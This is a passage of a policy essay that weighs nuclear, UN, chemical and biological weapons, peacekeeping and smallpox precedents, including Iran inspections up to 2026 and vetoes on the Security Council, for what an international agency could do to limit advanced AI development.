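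In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) called the agency's safeguarding "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq, and thought it had helped reverse most of the breaches it found, though not North Korea's. That is a fair judgement of its record on detection, but governments did more to bring about the reversals. Libya, for example, gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States.

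### Did the treaty make the difference?

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he gave his warning, so his figures are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Comparing members with non-members is also a poor guide to a treaty's effect. Suppose 90 of 100 countries never want a bomb, and all 90 join a treaty. The other ten want a bomb and build one, but five of them join the treaty and five stay out. About 5 per cent of members would then have a bomb, compared with every non-member, even though the treaty had not changed any country's behaviour.

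In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct statistically for the fact that governments less interested in a bomb were more likely to ratify the treaty. They found that countries that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best quantitative evidence that the treaty itself had an effect, but no such correction is perfect, because nobody can directly measure how much a government wanted a bomb.

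Other studies point to American protection and the threat of American sanctions. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that countries under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek their own weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have a poor record against programmes already under way, but that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting programmes.

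South Korea shows why these causes are hard to separate. It ratified the treaty in 1975 while secretly pursuing a bomb, and it dropped the effort under American pressure. The American threats were probably the main reason it stopped, but the treaty made it harder to start again because South Korea had formally promised not to build a bomb and had to satisfy inspectors.

If the treaty depended heavily on pressure from the strongest powers, AI is a harder case, because no protector can threaten to abandon the United States or China, as the United States could with South Korea.

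### Iran from the 2015 deal to the wars

Iran is the longest test of what inspectors can do when a treaty member is determined to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. In 2002 exiles revealed secret nuclear sites there. The IAEA investigated, its Board found Iran in breach, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Wasil recounts that the sanctions led to talks and then to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power station fuel, and could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium.

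The deal aimed to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb once it had decided to. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* puts the target at about a year, which would have given other governments months to notice and respond.

In 2018 the first Trump administration withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions. It argued that the deal gave Iran too much and lacked adequate inspections, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons.

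On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined in, and the fighting lasted 12 days. Their attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That war has also damaged nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

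Inspectors can now check very little in Iran. The IAEA told its Board in November 2026 that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. It has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it holds nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day the bombing started.

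The largest worry is Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors should check it every month but have not seen it for a year and a half. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as one "significant quantity", so Iran would have between ten and eleven of them. This fits the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, that Iran could build up to ten bombs.

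Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that what inspectors learn must stay confidential. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the interruption was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Grossi has told the Security Council that Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access. He is right, but a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

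The strikes damaged Iran's known plants, but they also ended the monitoring that had let the IAEA report Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram. MIRI's draft treaty on AI could face the same problem, because it relies on inspections and keeps bombing as a last resort. A government could hide copies of an AI model from inspectors more easily than Iran could hide uranium after the attack.

### The powers that kept their bombs

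The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop its most powerful members from building more weapons. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The number has since fallen by more than 80 per cent, to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster.

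The cuts in nuclear arsenals came mainly from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow. A 1972 interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of ground-based missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. These treaties are better precedents for a deal on AI than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the two leading rivals limited their own weapons and let each other check.

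New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that, for the first time in decades, no bilateral treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. They mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

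China has little reason to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China could easily accept an equal limit only if it were far below what the other two now have, and a freeze at current numbers would keep China's arsenal much smaller than theirs. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons.

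The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

States without nuclear weapons have little power to hold the others to Article VI. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a conference to review it about every five years. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, delegates from 130 states failed to agree on an eight-page text, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on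 keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The treaty remains in force because its rules do not depend on these conferences, but members cannot use the conferences to impose anything on a great power.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to slowing AI is the ban on testing, because it limits how much weapons can improve rather than how many a country may own. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, none of the five recognised nuclear powers announced another test explosion for decades afterwards. American officials now allege that China has resumed testing.

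This restraint is encouraging, because the strongest states gave up something useful without a world government to force them. But by then they had designs they trusted from more than 2,000 explosions, and they could still study their weapons with computers and small experiments. A similar ban for AI would require developers to stop building new models while each one was still much better than the last.

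### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both suggested an AI agency like the IAEA by mid-2023. The sharpest critics of the idea argue that the IAEA, whose success they do not deny, had an easier technology to control.

In 2023, Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, objected that bombs need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software. They also thought that no hard evidence supported the fear of catastrophe, and that this fear was distracting governments from harm AI was already doing. The evidence has grown since then. The attack on Hugging Face shows that developers can lose control of a model, though not that the result would be a catastrophe for humanity.

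AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) offers three reasons for rejecting the comparison.

1. *AI has far more uses.* Nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Controls on AI would affect almost every industry.
2. *AI has no ingredient that governments can reliably withhold.* The article describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others need. It argues that chips leak through smuggling and that other countries will learn to make them.
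3. *AI has no single threshold.* Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. AI becomes more useful by degrees, so having it or not having it is not the question.

The first reason is a strong argument against treating all AI like uranium, but most proposals to manage the pace would regulate only the largest training runs and leave existing uses alone. The second is partly a prediction about how long chips will stay scarce, and estimates of improving efficiency suggest that controls would weaken within years. The third is the most serious problem for an inspector. The IAEA can look for enrichment above a set percentage because physics determines what the material could do, whereas an AI inspector would have to enforce a threshold that was based on guesswork and had to be moved repeatedly. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might create a real threshold by giving its maker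 a lasting lead, but nobody could say beforehand where it was.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* similarly concludes that Eisenhower could offer reactors and forbid bombs, but AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" version to leave out of the offer. It suggests "if-then commitments", a kind of capability limit under which developers continue unless tests show one of the dangerous abilities they agreed on in advance.

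The critics prefer other models. Afina and Lewis suggested an approval process for AI products modelled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body that gathers evidence, like the UN's climate panel. AI Frontiers favours standards organisations such as those for aviation and telecommunications. These models would suit most AI products, but none would let anyone slow the leading developers across borders, because a drug regulator has power only in its own country and a scientific panel can only advise.

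The idea has opponents even within the nuclear field. Grossi came out against global control of AI in July 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thought an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because AI's spread is hard to control.

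Wasil and Brundage defend a more modest version. Wasil thinks inspectors are worth having because they give governments facts they can trust, even if governments then disagree about what to do. Because he expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, he would use an agreement to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than rely on it to hold AI back permanently. The 2015 Iran deal offers some support for this, since it restrained Iran for a few years before breaking down after the United States withdrew in 2018.

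Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote about a possible AI agency during the bombing of Iran. He thinks it would need access to large data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts, and that the supply of chips is easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains. The agency could check whether everyone with a great deal of computing power met minimum safety rules, which would reassure rivals that nobody was abandoning all caution. But the IAEA already had access and credibility in Iran, and these did not prevent war. Brundage concluded that such an agency might be necessary but would not be sufficient.

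He also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but could not see whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli officials reportedly disagreed about that. An AI agency might know where the ten largest data centres were and still miss a company switching off a safety feature that slowed its automated research. Brundage warned that some important changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds. Monthly visits suit uranium because turning it into a bomb takes weeks. At a large data centre, inspectors would need to monitor continuously and have the authority to stop a run at once. The IAEA has never had such authority.

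Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors do not police the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers, which voluntarily open only some of their civil plants to inspection. Both sides of this dispute tend to overlook this. An AI treaty that closely followed this model would let the United States and China keep developing the most advanced models while all other countries promised not to, in return for access to the benefits.

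Such a treaty could still be useful, because limiting the number of countries able to build AGI would give Washington and Beijing more time to reach a deal. Other countries would probably demand that the two leading countries promise restraint in return, and they would have good reason to ask for dates and numbers, given the history of Article VI.

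## The UN's record on war, atrocities and banned weapons

Nuclear inspectors can report a violation but cannot punish it. The UN Security Council can, but how much it uses that power depends on whether its five permanent members agree.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council's permanent members agreed enough to act. The Council demanded a withdrawal the same day, imposed a trade embargo within a week and authorised force in November. An American-led coalition had driven Iraq out by the end of February 1991, and UN inspectors then destroyed most of Iraq's remaining chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Such agreement had been rare during the Cold War, when the Council imposed sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's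 work.

Iraq was a middle-sized country with no protector among the five. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

### Soldiers on loan

Most of the UN's work on war is peacekeeping rather than military campaigns like the one in Kuwait. It usually sends peacekeepers after a ceasefire and with the host government's consent. The Secretary-General's staff propose the force's tasks and size. The Council then votes on a mandate that sets the maximum number of troops, what they may do and when the mission ends, often after a year.

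UN officials next ask governments for soldiers. The UN pays each government a flat rate of roughly $1,400 per soldier per month. That is more than a soldier costs in Nepal or Rwanda but far less than in Germany, which helps explain why most peacekeepers come from poorer countries. The General Assembly charges the Security Council's permanent members extra for peacekeeping, and the United States and China together owe about half the cost.

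UN peacekeeping costs about $5.5 billion a year, roughly 0.2 per cent of world military spending, but it still runs short of money. In October 2025 UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of their peacekeepers, largely because the United States had not paid its share.

Because mandates expire, any permanent member can also end a mission by blocking its renewal. The UN had kept a mission in Western Sahara for 35 years when its mandate came up for renewal in October 2026. Russia vetoed a US proposal to endorse Moroccan sovereignty and close the mission the following April. Russia's own proposal, a plain one-year extension, got only three votes, so the mandate lapsed the next day (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Either draft would have kept the mission going for at least six months.

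### Do peacekeepers make a difference?

Early UN peacekeeping missions had a fairly simple job. Middle East Policy Council's *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace* describes how they stood between two armies and checked that neither used the pause in fighting to improve its position. Since the 1990s, the UN has mostly sent peacekeepers into civil wars, in larger numbers and with broader tasks.

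A simple comparison of countries with and without peacekeepers is misleading, because the UN tends to go where peace is least secure. Suppose that without peacekeepers, war returns within five years after 20 per cent of easy ceasefires and 80 per cent of hard ones, and that a UN mission halves the risk. If the UN goes to all the hard cases and none of the easy ones, war returns in 40 per cent of the places with peacekeepers and 20 per cent of those without, so the missions look harmful even though they work. Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have the opposite bias, because the treaty attracted the countries that least wanted a bomb and so looks more effective than it is.

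Researchers have dealt with this in three ways. Some measure what makes a case hard, such as the strength of the rebels or the number already killed, and correct for it statistically. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti instead matched each country that had a mission with a similar one that did not. They found that missions made peace last longer after a civil war but had no detectable effect on ending one still under way. In *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek used the rotation of African countries through the Security Council. Those with more influence there get more peacekeepers sent to the places they care about. The rotation has little to do with how dangerous those places are, so the number of peacekeepers sent depends partly on chance. They too found that peacekeepers protected civilians.

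The best-known work on how long peace lasts is Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008). Fortna compared ceasefires with and without peacekeepers in civil wars after the Cold War, and interviewed former enemies in Sierra Leone, Mozambique and Bangladesh. She confirmed that peacekeepers go to the harder cases and, after correcting for that, found that they cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. For example, halving the risk of renewed war from 2 per cent a month to 1 per cent raises the chance that peace lasts five years from about 30 per cent to about 55 per cent.

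Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, studied killings rather than whether war resumed. They compared the number of UN troops, police and observers in African conflicts with the number of civilians killed each month from 1991 to 2008. They found that several thousand troops and several hundred police greatly reduced the killing. Their model predicted 106 deaths a month in a conflict with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000, which is equivalent to each extra thousand troops preventing about 39 per cent of the remaining killings.

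The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the model assumes that every extra thousand troops has the same proportional effect. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis of the data in 2014, and the three researchers replied in 2015.

In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) simulated what the UN could have achieved from 2001 to 2013 under different peacekeeping policies. They based the simulation on estimates of how missions affect the chance that a war starts, escalates, continues or returns. In their simulation, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds and prevented 150,000 deaths, compared with having no missions. That is about $1.3 million per life saved, without counting the other damage prevented.

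The simulation leaves out the politics of getting a mission approved. According to an account of it from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), strong missions could have contained most of the six major wars of 2013, which were in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Syria and Pakistan. But Russia would not have accepted a strong UN force in Syria against its ally's wishes, and Pakistan, a nuclear power, would hardly have invited one.

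Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the whole field in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They considered it settled that peacekeeping works, and said researchers should now study which practices and mandates work best. They acknowledged that missions also have well-known problems, including sexual abuse by peacekeepers. Dorn and Collins (2020), in *Peacekeeping works*, went further and argued that even missions that fail in some respects do more good than harm. Collins belongs to a world federalist group, so the verdict is partly an advocate's, but the statistical studies broadly support it.

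These studies offer less evidence that peacekeepers can restrain governments. Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson found in *Protection through Presence* (2019) that peacekeepers protected civilians against rebels but struggled to protect them against government forces. A government can withdraw its consent, block the roads or expel the mission. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities?* cited South Sudan, where mass atrocities took place with UN forces in the country. The Security Council's permanent members had also allowed every mission in the data. Peacekeeping is therefore good evidence that an international body can do a job competently, but not that it can overrule a strong state.

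### Rwanda and Srebrenica

The UN's worst failures came in the 1990s, when the permanent members got on better than at any other time. In late 1993 the Council sent a mission of up to 2,548 troops to Rwanda to help carry out a peace agreement. On 11 January 1994 its commander, Roméo Dallaire, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsi civilians. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons because it thought this would exceed the mission's mandate.

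The genocide began on the night of 6 April. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the mission to about 270. In mid-May it authorised 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to provide them, and only 550 had arrived by 25 July. By then about 800,000 people were dead, and Tutsi-led rebels had ended the killing by winning the war.

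The UN's inquiry, led by former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, reported in December 1999. It blamed a lack of resources and political will throughout the UN system, and concluded that even the original 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. Security Council Report lists Rwanda among the places where the veto or its threat hampered efforts to save lives. The list of Security Council vetoes kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library contains none on Rwanda, though a threat can work without being recorded. The United States, which had lost 18 soldiers in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, did not want another African mission, and few other governments did either.

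In Bosnia the Council promised more protection than it was willing to provide. In 1993 it declared the town of Srebrenica a "safe area". UN commanders estimated that deterring attacks on Srebrenica and five other safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council approved a smaller plan with 7,600. The mandate, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes, let peacekeepers use force against attacks on the safe areas, but only "acting in self-defense". In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers there and then murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

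Secretary-General Kofi Annan published the UN's report on Srebrenica in November 1999. It found that the Security Council had created the safe areas without both sides' consent or a credible deterrent, and that the UN had insisted on staying neutral during a campaign of murder. NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs weeks after the massacre. A peace deal followed, some 60,000 NATO-led troops enforced it, and the war has not resumed.

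In response to these disasters, the Council gave its 1999 mission in Sierra Leone the first explicit mandate to protect civilians, and nearly every large mission since has had one. The disasters also show that governments can agree unanimously on a goal and still refuse the staff, money and authority to reach it. An AI agency could face the same problem. If its inspectors needed headquarters' permission to enter a data centre, they could be refused, as Dallaire was.

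### What the veto blocks

The UN's founders intended the veto to keep the great powers in the organization. The United States had never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, where any council member could block action. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the sponsoring governments said they could not be expected to take on serious duties under decisions they had not agreed to. According to Security Council Report, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, warned smaller countries that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up a copy of the draft.

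These totals, from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), run to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

These vetoes add up to 320. Russia and China each cast one more in September 2026, and Russia cast another on Western Sahara in October, bringing the total to at least 323. Vetoes blocked 30 proposals in the 25 years to 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 in the following ten years, or 3.7 a year.

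Syria's civil war accounts for much of the increase. From 2011 Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten of them. Russia has also vetoed four draft resolutions on Ukraine and two amendments to another. The four include one on the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and one on the invasion of 2022. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States vetoed six drafts on the Gaza war, several of which demanded a ceasefire, and Russia and China vetoed two American drafts.

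Even these counts understate the veto's effect, because governments often drop or weaken resolutions they expect to be vetoed. In April 2026 the sponsors of a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz repeatedly weakened it in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, but both vetoed it, according to Lederer and Amiri (2026) in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*.

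Other countries have tried to shame the permanent members into restraint. Through a code of conduct, 130 states have called on Council members not to vote against credible action to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain have signed it, but the three permanent members that still use the veto have not. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also had to debate each veto within ten working days. The debate puts the vetoing country's reasons on record, but the Assembly cannot override the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains.

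### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the kind of inspectors that many people want for AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, can send them to any member country. Wasil notes that a member can also request a "challenge inspection" of another member with as little as 12 hours' notice, though no country has ever done so.

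In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's protector, wanted to prevent them, so the two powers agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams removed them all by June 2014, during a civil war. The United States neutralised the most dangerous chemicals aboard a ship at sea.

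Syria's chemical disarmament was one of the most impressive acts of disarmament on record, but it was incomplete. Syrian forces went on to drop chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Investigators appointed jointly by the Council and the OPCW blamed the government for that attack and several others. Russia rejected their findings and, in October and November 2017, vetoed three resolutions that would have renewed their mandate, which then expired. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites without the Council's permission.

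The investigation survived because the OPCW has its own founding treaty, under which no member has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had carried out attacks in Syria. That team also blamed the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. They could go no further because sanctions binding on every country would have needed the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, inspectors learned of more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites, whereas the old government had declared fewer than 30.

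Russia has since used the same method elsewhere. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. In September 2026 Russia and China did the same to the panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, although the vote was 11 to 2 in favour of renewal (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions on both countries still apply, but the UN experts who reported on violations are gone. An AI agency could avoid this weakness by having its own founding treaty and no expiry date, so that its inspectors would never depend on a vote in the Council.

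### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention but no inspectors, only a support office with a few staff.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American suspicions remained unproven until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

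Negotiators spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss violations and expose commercial secrets and biodefence research. Violations are hard to detect because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a few flasks are easy to destroy before a visit. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system.

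A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Its proposal for an investigation got two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. American officials thought the charge was propaganda, but the United States could have vetoed the inquiry even if the charge had been true.

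A ban on superintelligence without inspectors would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most members would probably comply, since few can build superintelligence. The Soviet case suggests that a great power which signed in bad faith could hide a very large project for well over a decade. AI development is now harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it needs more chips and electricity, but this difference will shrink if training comes to need less of both.

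### A law for every country

Treaties bind only the countries that join them. In April 2004 the Security Council tried to get around this limit with Resolution 1540. Investigators had just exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Much of the network's activity was legal in the countries where it operated.

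The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. Fifteen governments voted for the resolution, and it became binding on all other states without any parliament having to ratify it. Some of those states objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature, though nobody had elected its members for that purpose.

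The resolution sets no penalties, and states report to a committee advised by a small group of experts. More than 180 governments have sent in at least one report, and many have passed new laws, though poorer countries often lack the staff to apply them.

The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, requiring every country to license training runs above a set size, protect the weights of advanced models from theft and track AI chips. That would address the weakest link problem, in which a company moves to whichever country has no rules. It would also be much faster than a treaty, since the Council can adopt a resolution within days.

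The reach of an AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would depend on how it defined a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 defines one as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A private AI company with a government licence is arguably acting under lawful authority, even though it is not part of the government. An AI resolution with the same wording would stop rogue laboratories but not licensed ones, and each government would decide what to license. The permanent members accepted the 2004 text partly because it did not restrict their own arsenals.

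The American and Chinese governments could each veto a Security Council resolution that restricted them, but they might support a narrow measure, such as a duty to keep models that could help design a pathogen away from terrorists. If adopted without an end date, the measure would stay in force until the Council voted to repeal it, and any permanent member could veto the repeal. A permanent member could also veto Council action to enforce the measure against itself.

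### When the accused has a veto

The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list shows what happened when the Council considered military action by one of its own permanent members.

| Year | Action before the Council | Who vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Attack on Egypt by Israel, then Britain and France | France, United Kingdom |
| 1956 | Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising | Soviet Union |
| 1968 | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union |
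| 1980 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Soviet Union |
| 1983 | American invasion of Grenada | United States |
| 1989 | American invasion of Panama | United States, with France and the United Kingdom |
| 2022 | Russian invasion of Ukraine | Russia |

The Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain, but only from votes on settling it peacefully. Permanent members have mostly ignored the rule.

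Britain and France withdrew from Egypt in 1956, within about two months of invading. They gave way mainly because the United States refused to support the pound, which was falling fast. The General Assembly, where no veto applies, helped by creating the first armed UN peacekeeping force to take over from their troops, so they could present the retreat as a handover. The UN was useful once a stronger ally had settled the matter, but the United States and China have no stronger ally to press them in the same way.

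Chemical disarmament gives more reason for hope. Russia and the United States, the two largest nuclear powers, let foreign inspectors from the OPCW watch them destroy all their declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Both missed their deadlines by years, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Both countries gave up chemical weapons they hardly needed, since gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and both had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Russia also did not give up everything. In 2018 attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia has lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faces American sanctions, but Wasil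 notes that no official OPCW investigation into the allegations followed.

The United States and China would have to give up far more under a limit on AGI. Judging by this record, neither would obey a limit just because the UN had voted for it, and the Security Council could not punish either for a breach. If both wanted a limit, they would have to negotiate the terms themselves, as the United States and Russia did over Syria in 2013. The Council could then make those terms binding on the other 191 UN members with a single vote.

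## The UN's record on disease, poverty and the environment

The UN system spends most of its money on aid, health and development, where the Security Council plays little part. The UN's admirers find their best examples in this work, the end of smallpox and the recovery of the ozone layer. The work also includes more than thirty years of climate talks that have not yet brought emissions down.

### How the world got rid of smallpox

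The severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In January 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate the disease within ten years. An estimated 10 to 15 million people in 44 countries had it that year, and by December 1976 only two known active cases remained, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a 1977 Royal Society paper.

The first plan for eradicating smallpox was mass vaccination. If each patient would infect five others on average in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once more than 80 per cent of people are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other on average. But 80 per cent of India's population was more than 400 million people, and smallpox kept spreading in crowded districts even where health workers had vaccinated most residents.

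When William Foege, an American doctor in Nigeria, had too little smallpox vaccine for everyone, he sent runners to every village within 30 miles to look for cases. He then vaccinated people only in the four places where they found any, which left the virus with no one to infect. This cheaper method, called "ring" vaccination, spread across West Africa and then to India, where 130,000 health workers took 20 months to eliminate the disease, according to the World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO's members declared the world free of smallpox in 1980.

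The method suited smallpox unusually well. The rash was easy to recognise, no animal carried the virus, and the vaccine worked even a few days after exposure. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the think tank CSIS, points out that governments and health agencies have tried to eradicate seven human diseases and have succeeded only with smallpox.

Eradicating smallpox was also very cheap. CGD, a development think tank, puts the cost at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Donors gave $98 million in all, and the countries that still had the disease spent $200 million. Every 26 days, the United States saves as much as it contributed in total, because it no longer has to vaccinate people against smallpox or treat the disease.

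The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958 and supplied most of the vaccine, while the United States provided much of the money. American support came late because Washington was backing a WHO campaign against malaria. By the mid-1960s that campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poorer countries. President Johnson wanted to show a commitment to international cooperation, so he backed smallpox eradication instead, according to the history site Bunk. CSIS attributes the superpowers' cooperation to WHO's role as a go-between, each side's own interest in the result, and health experts' freedom from politics.

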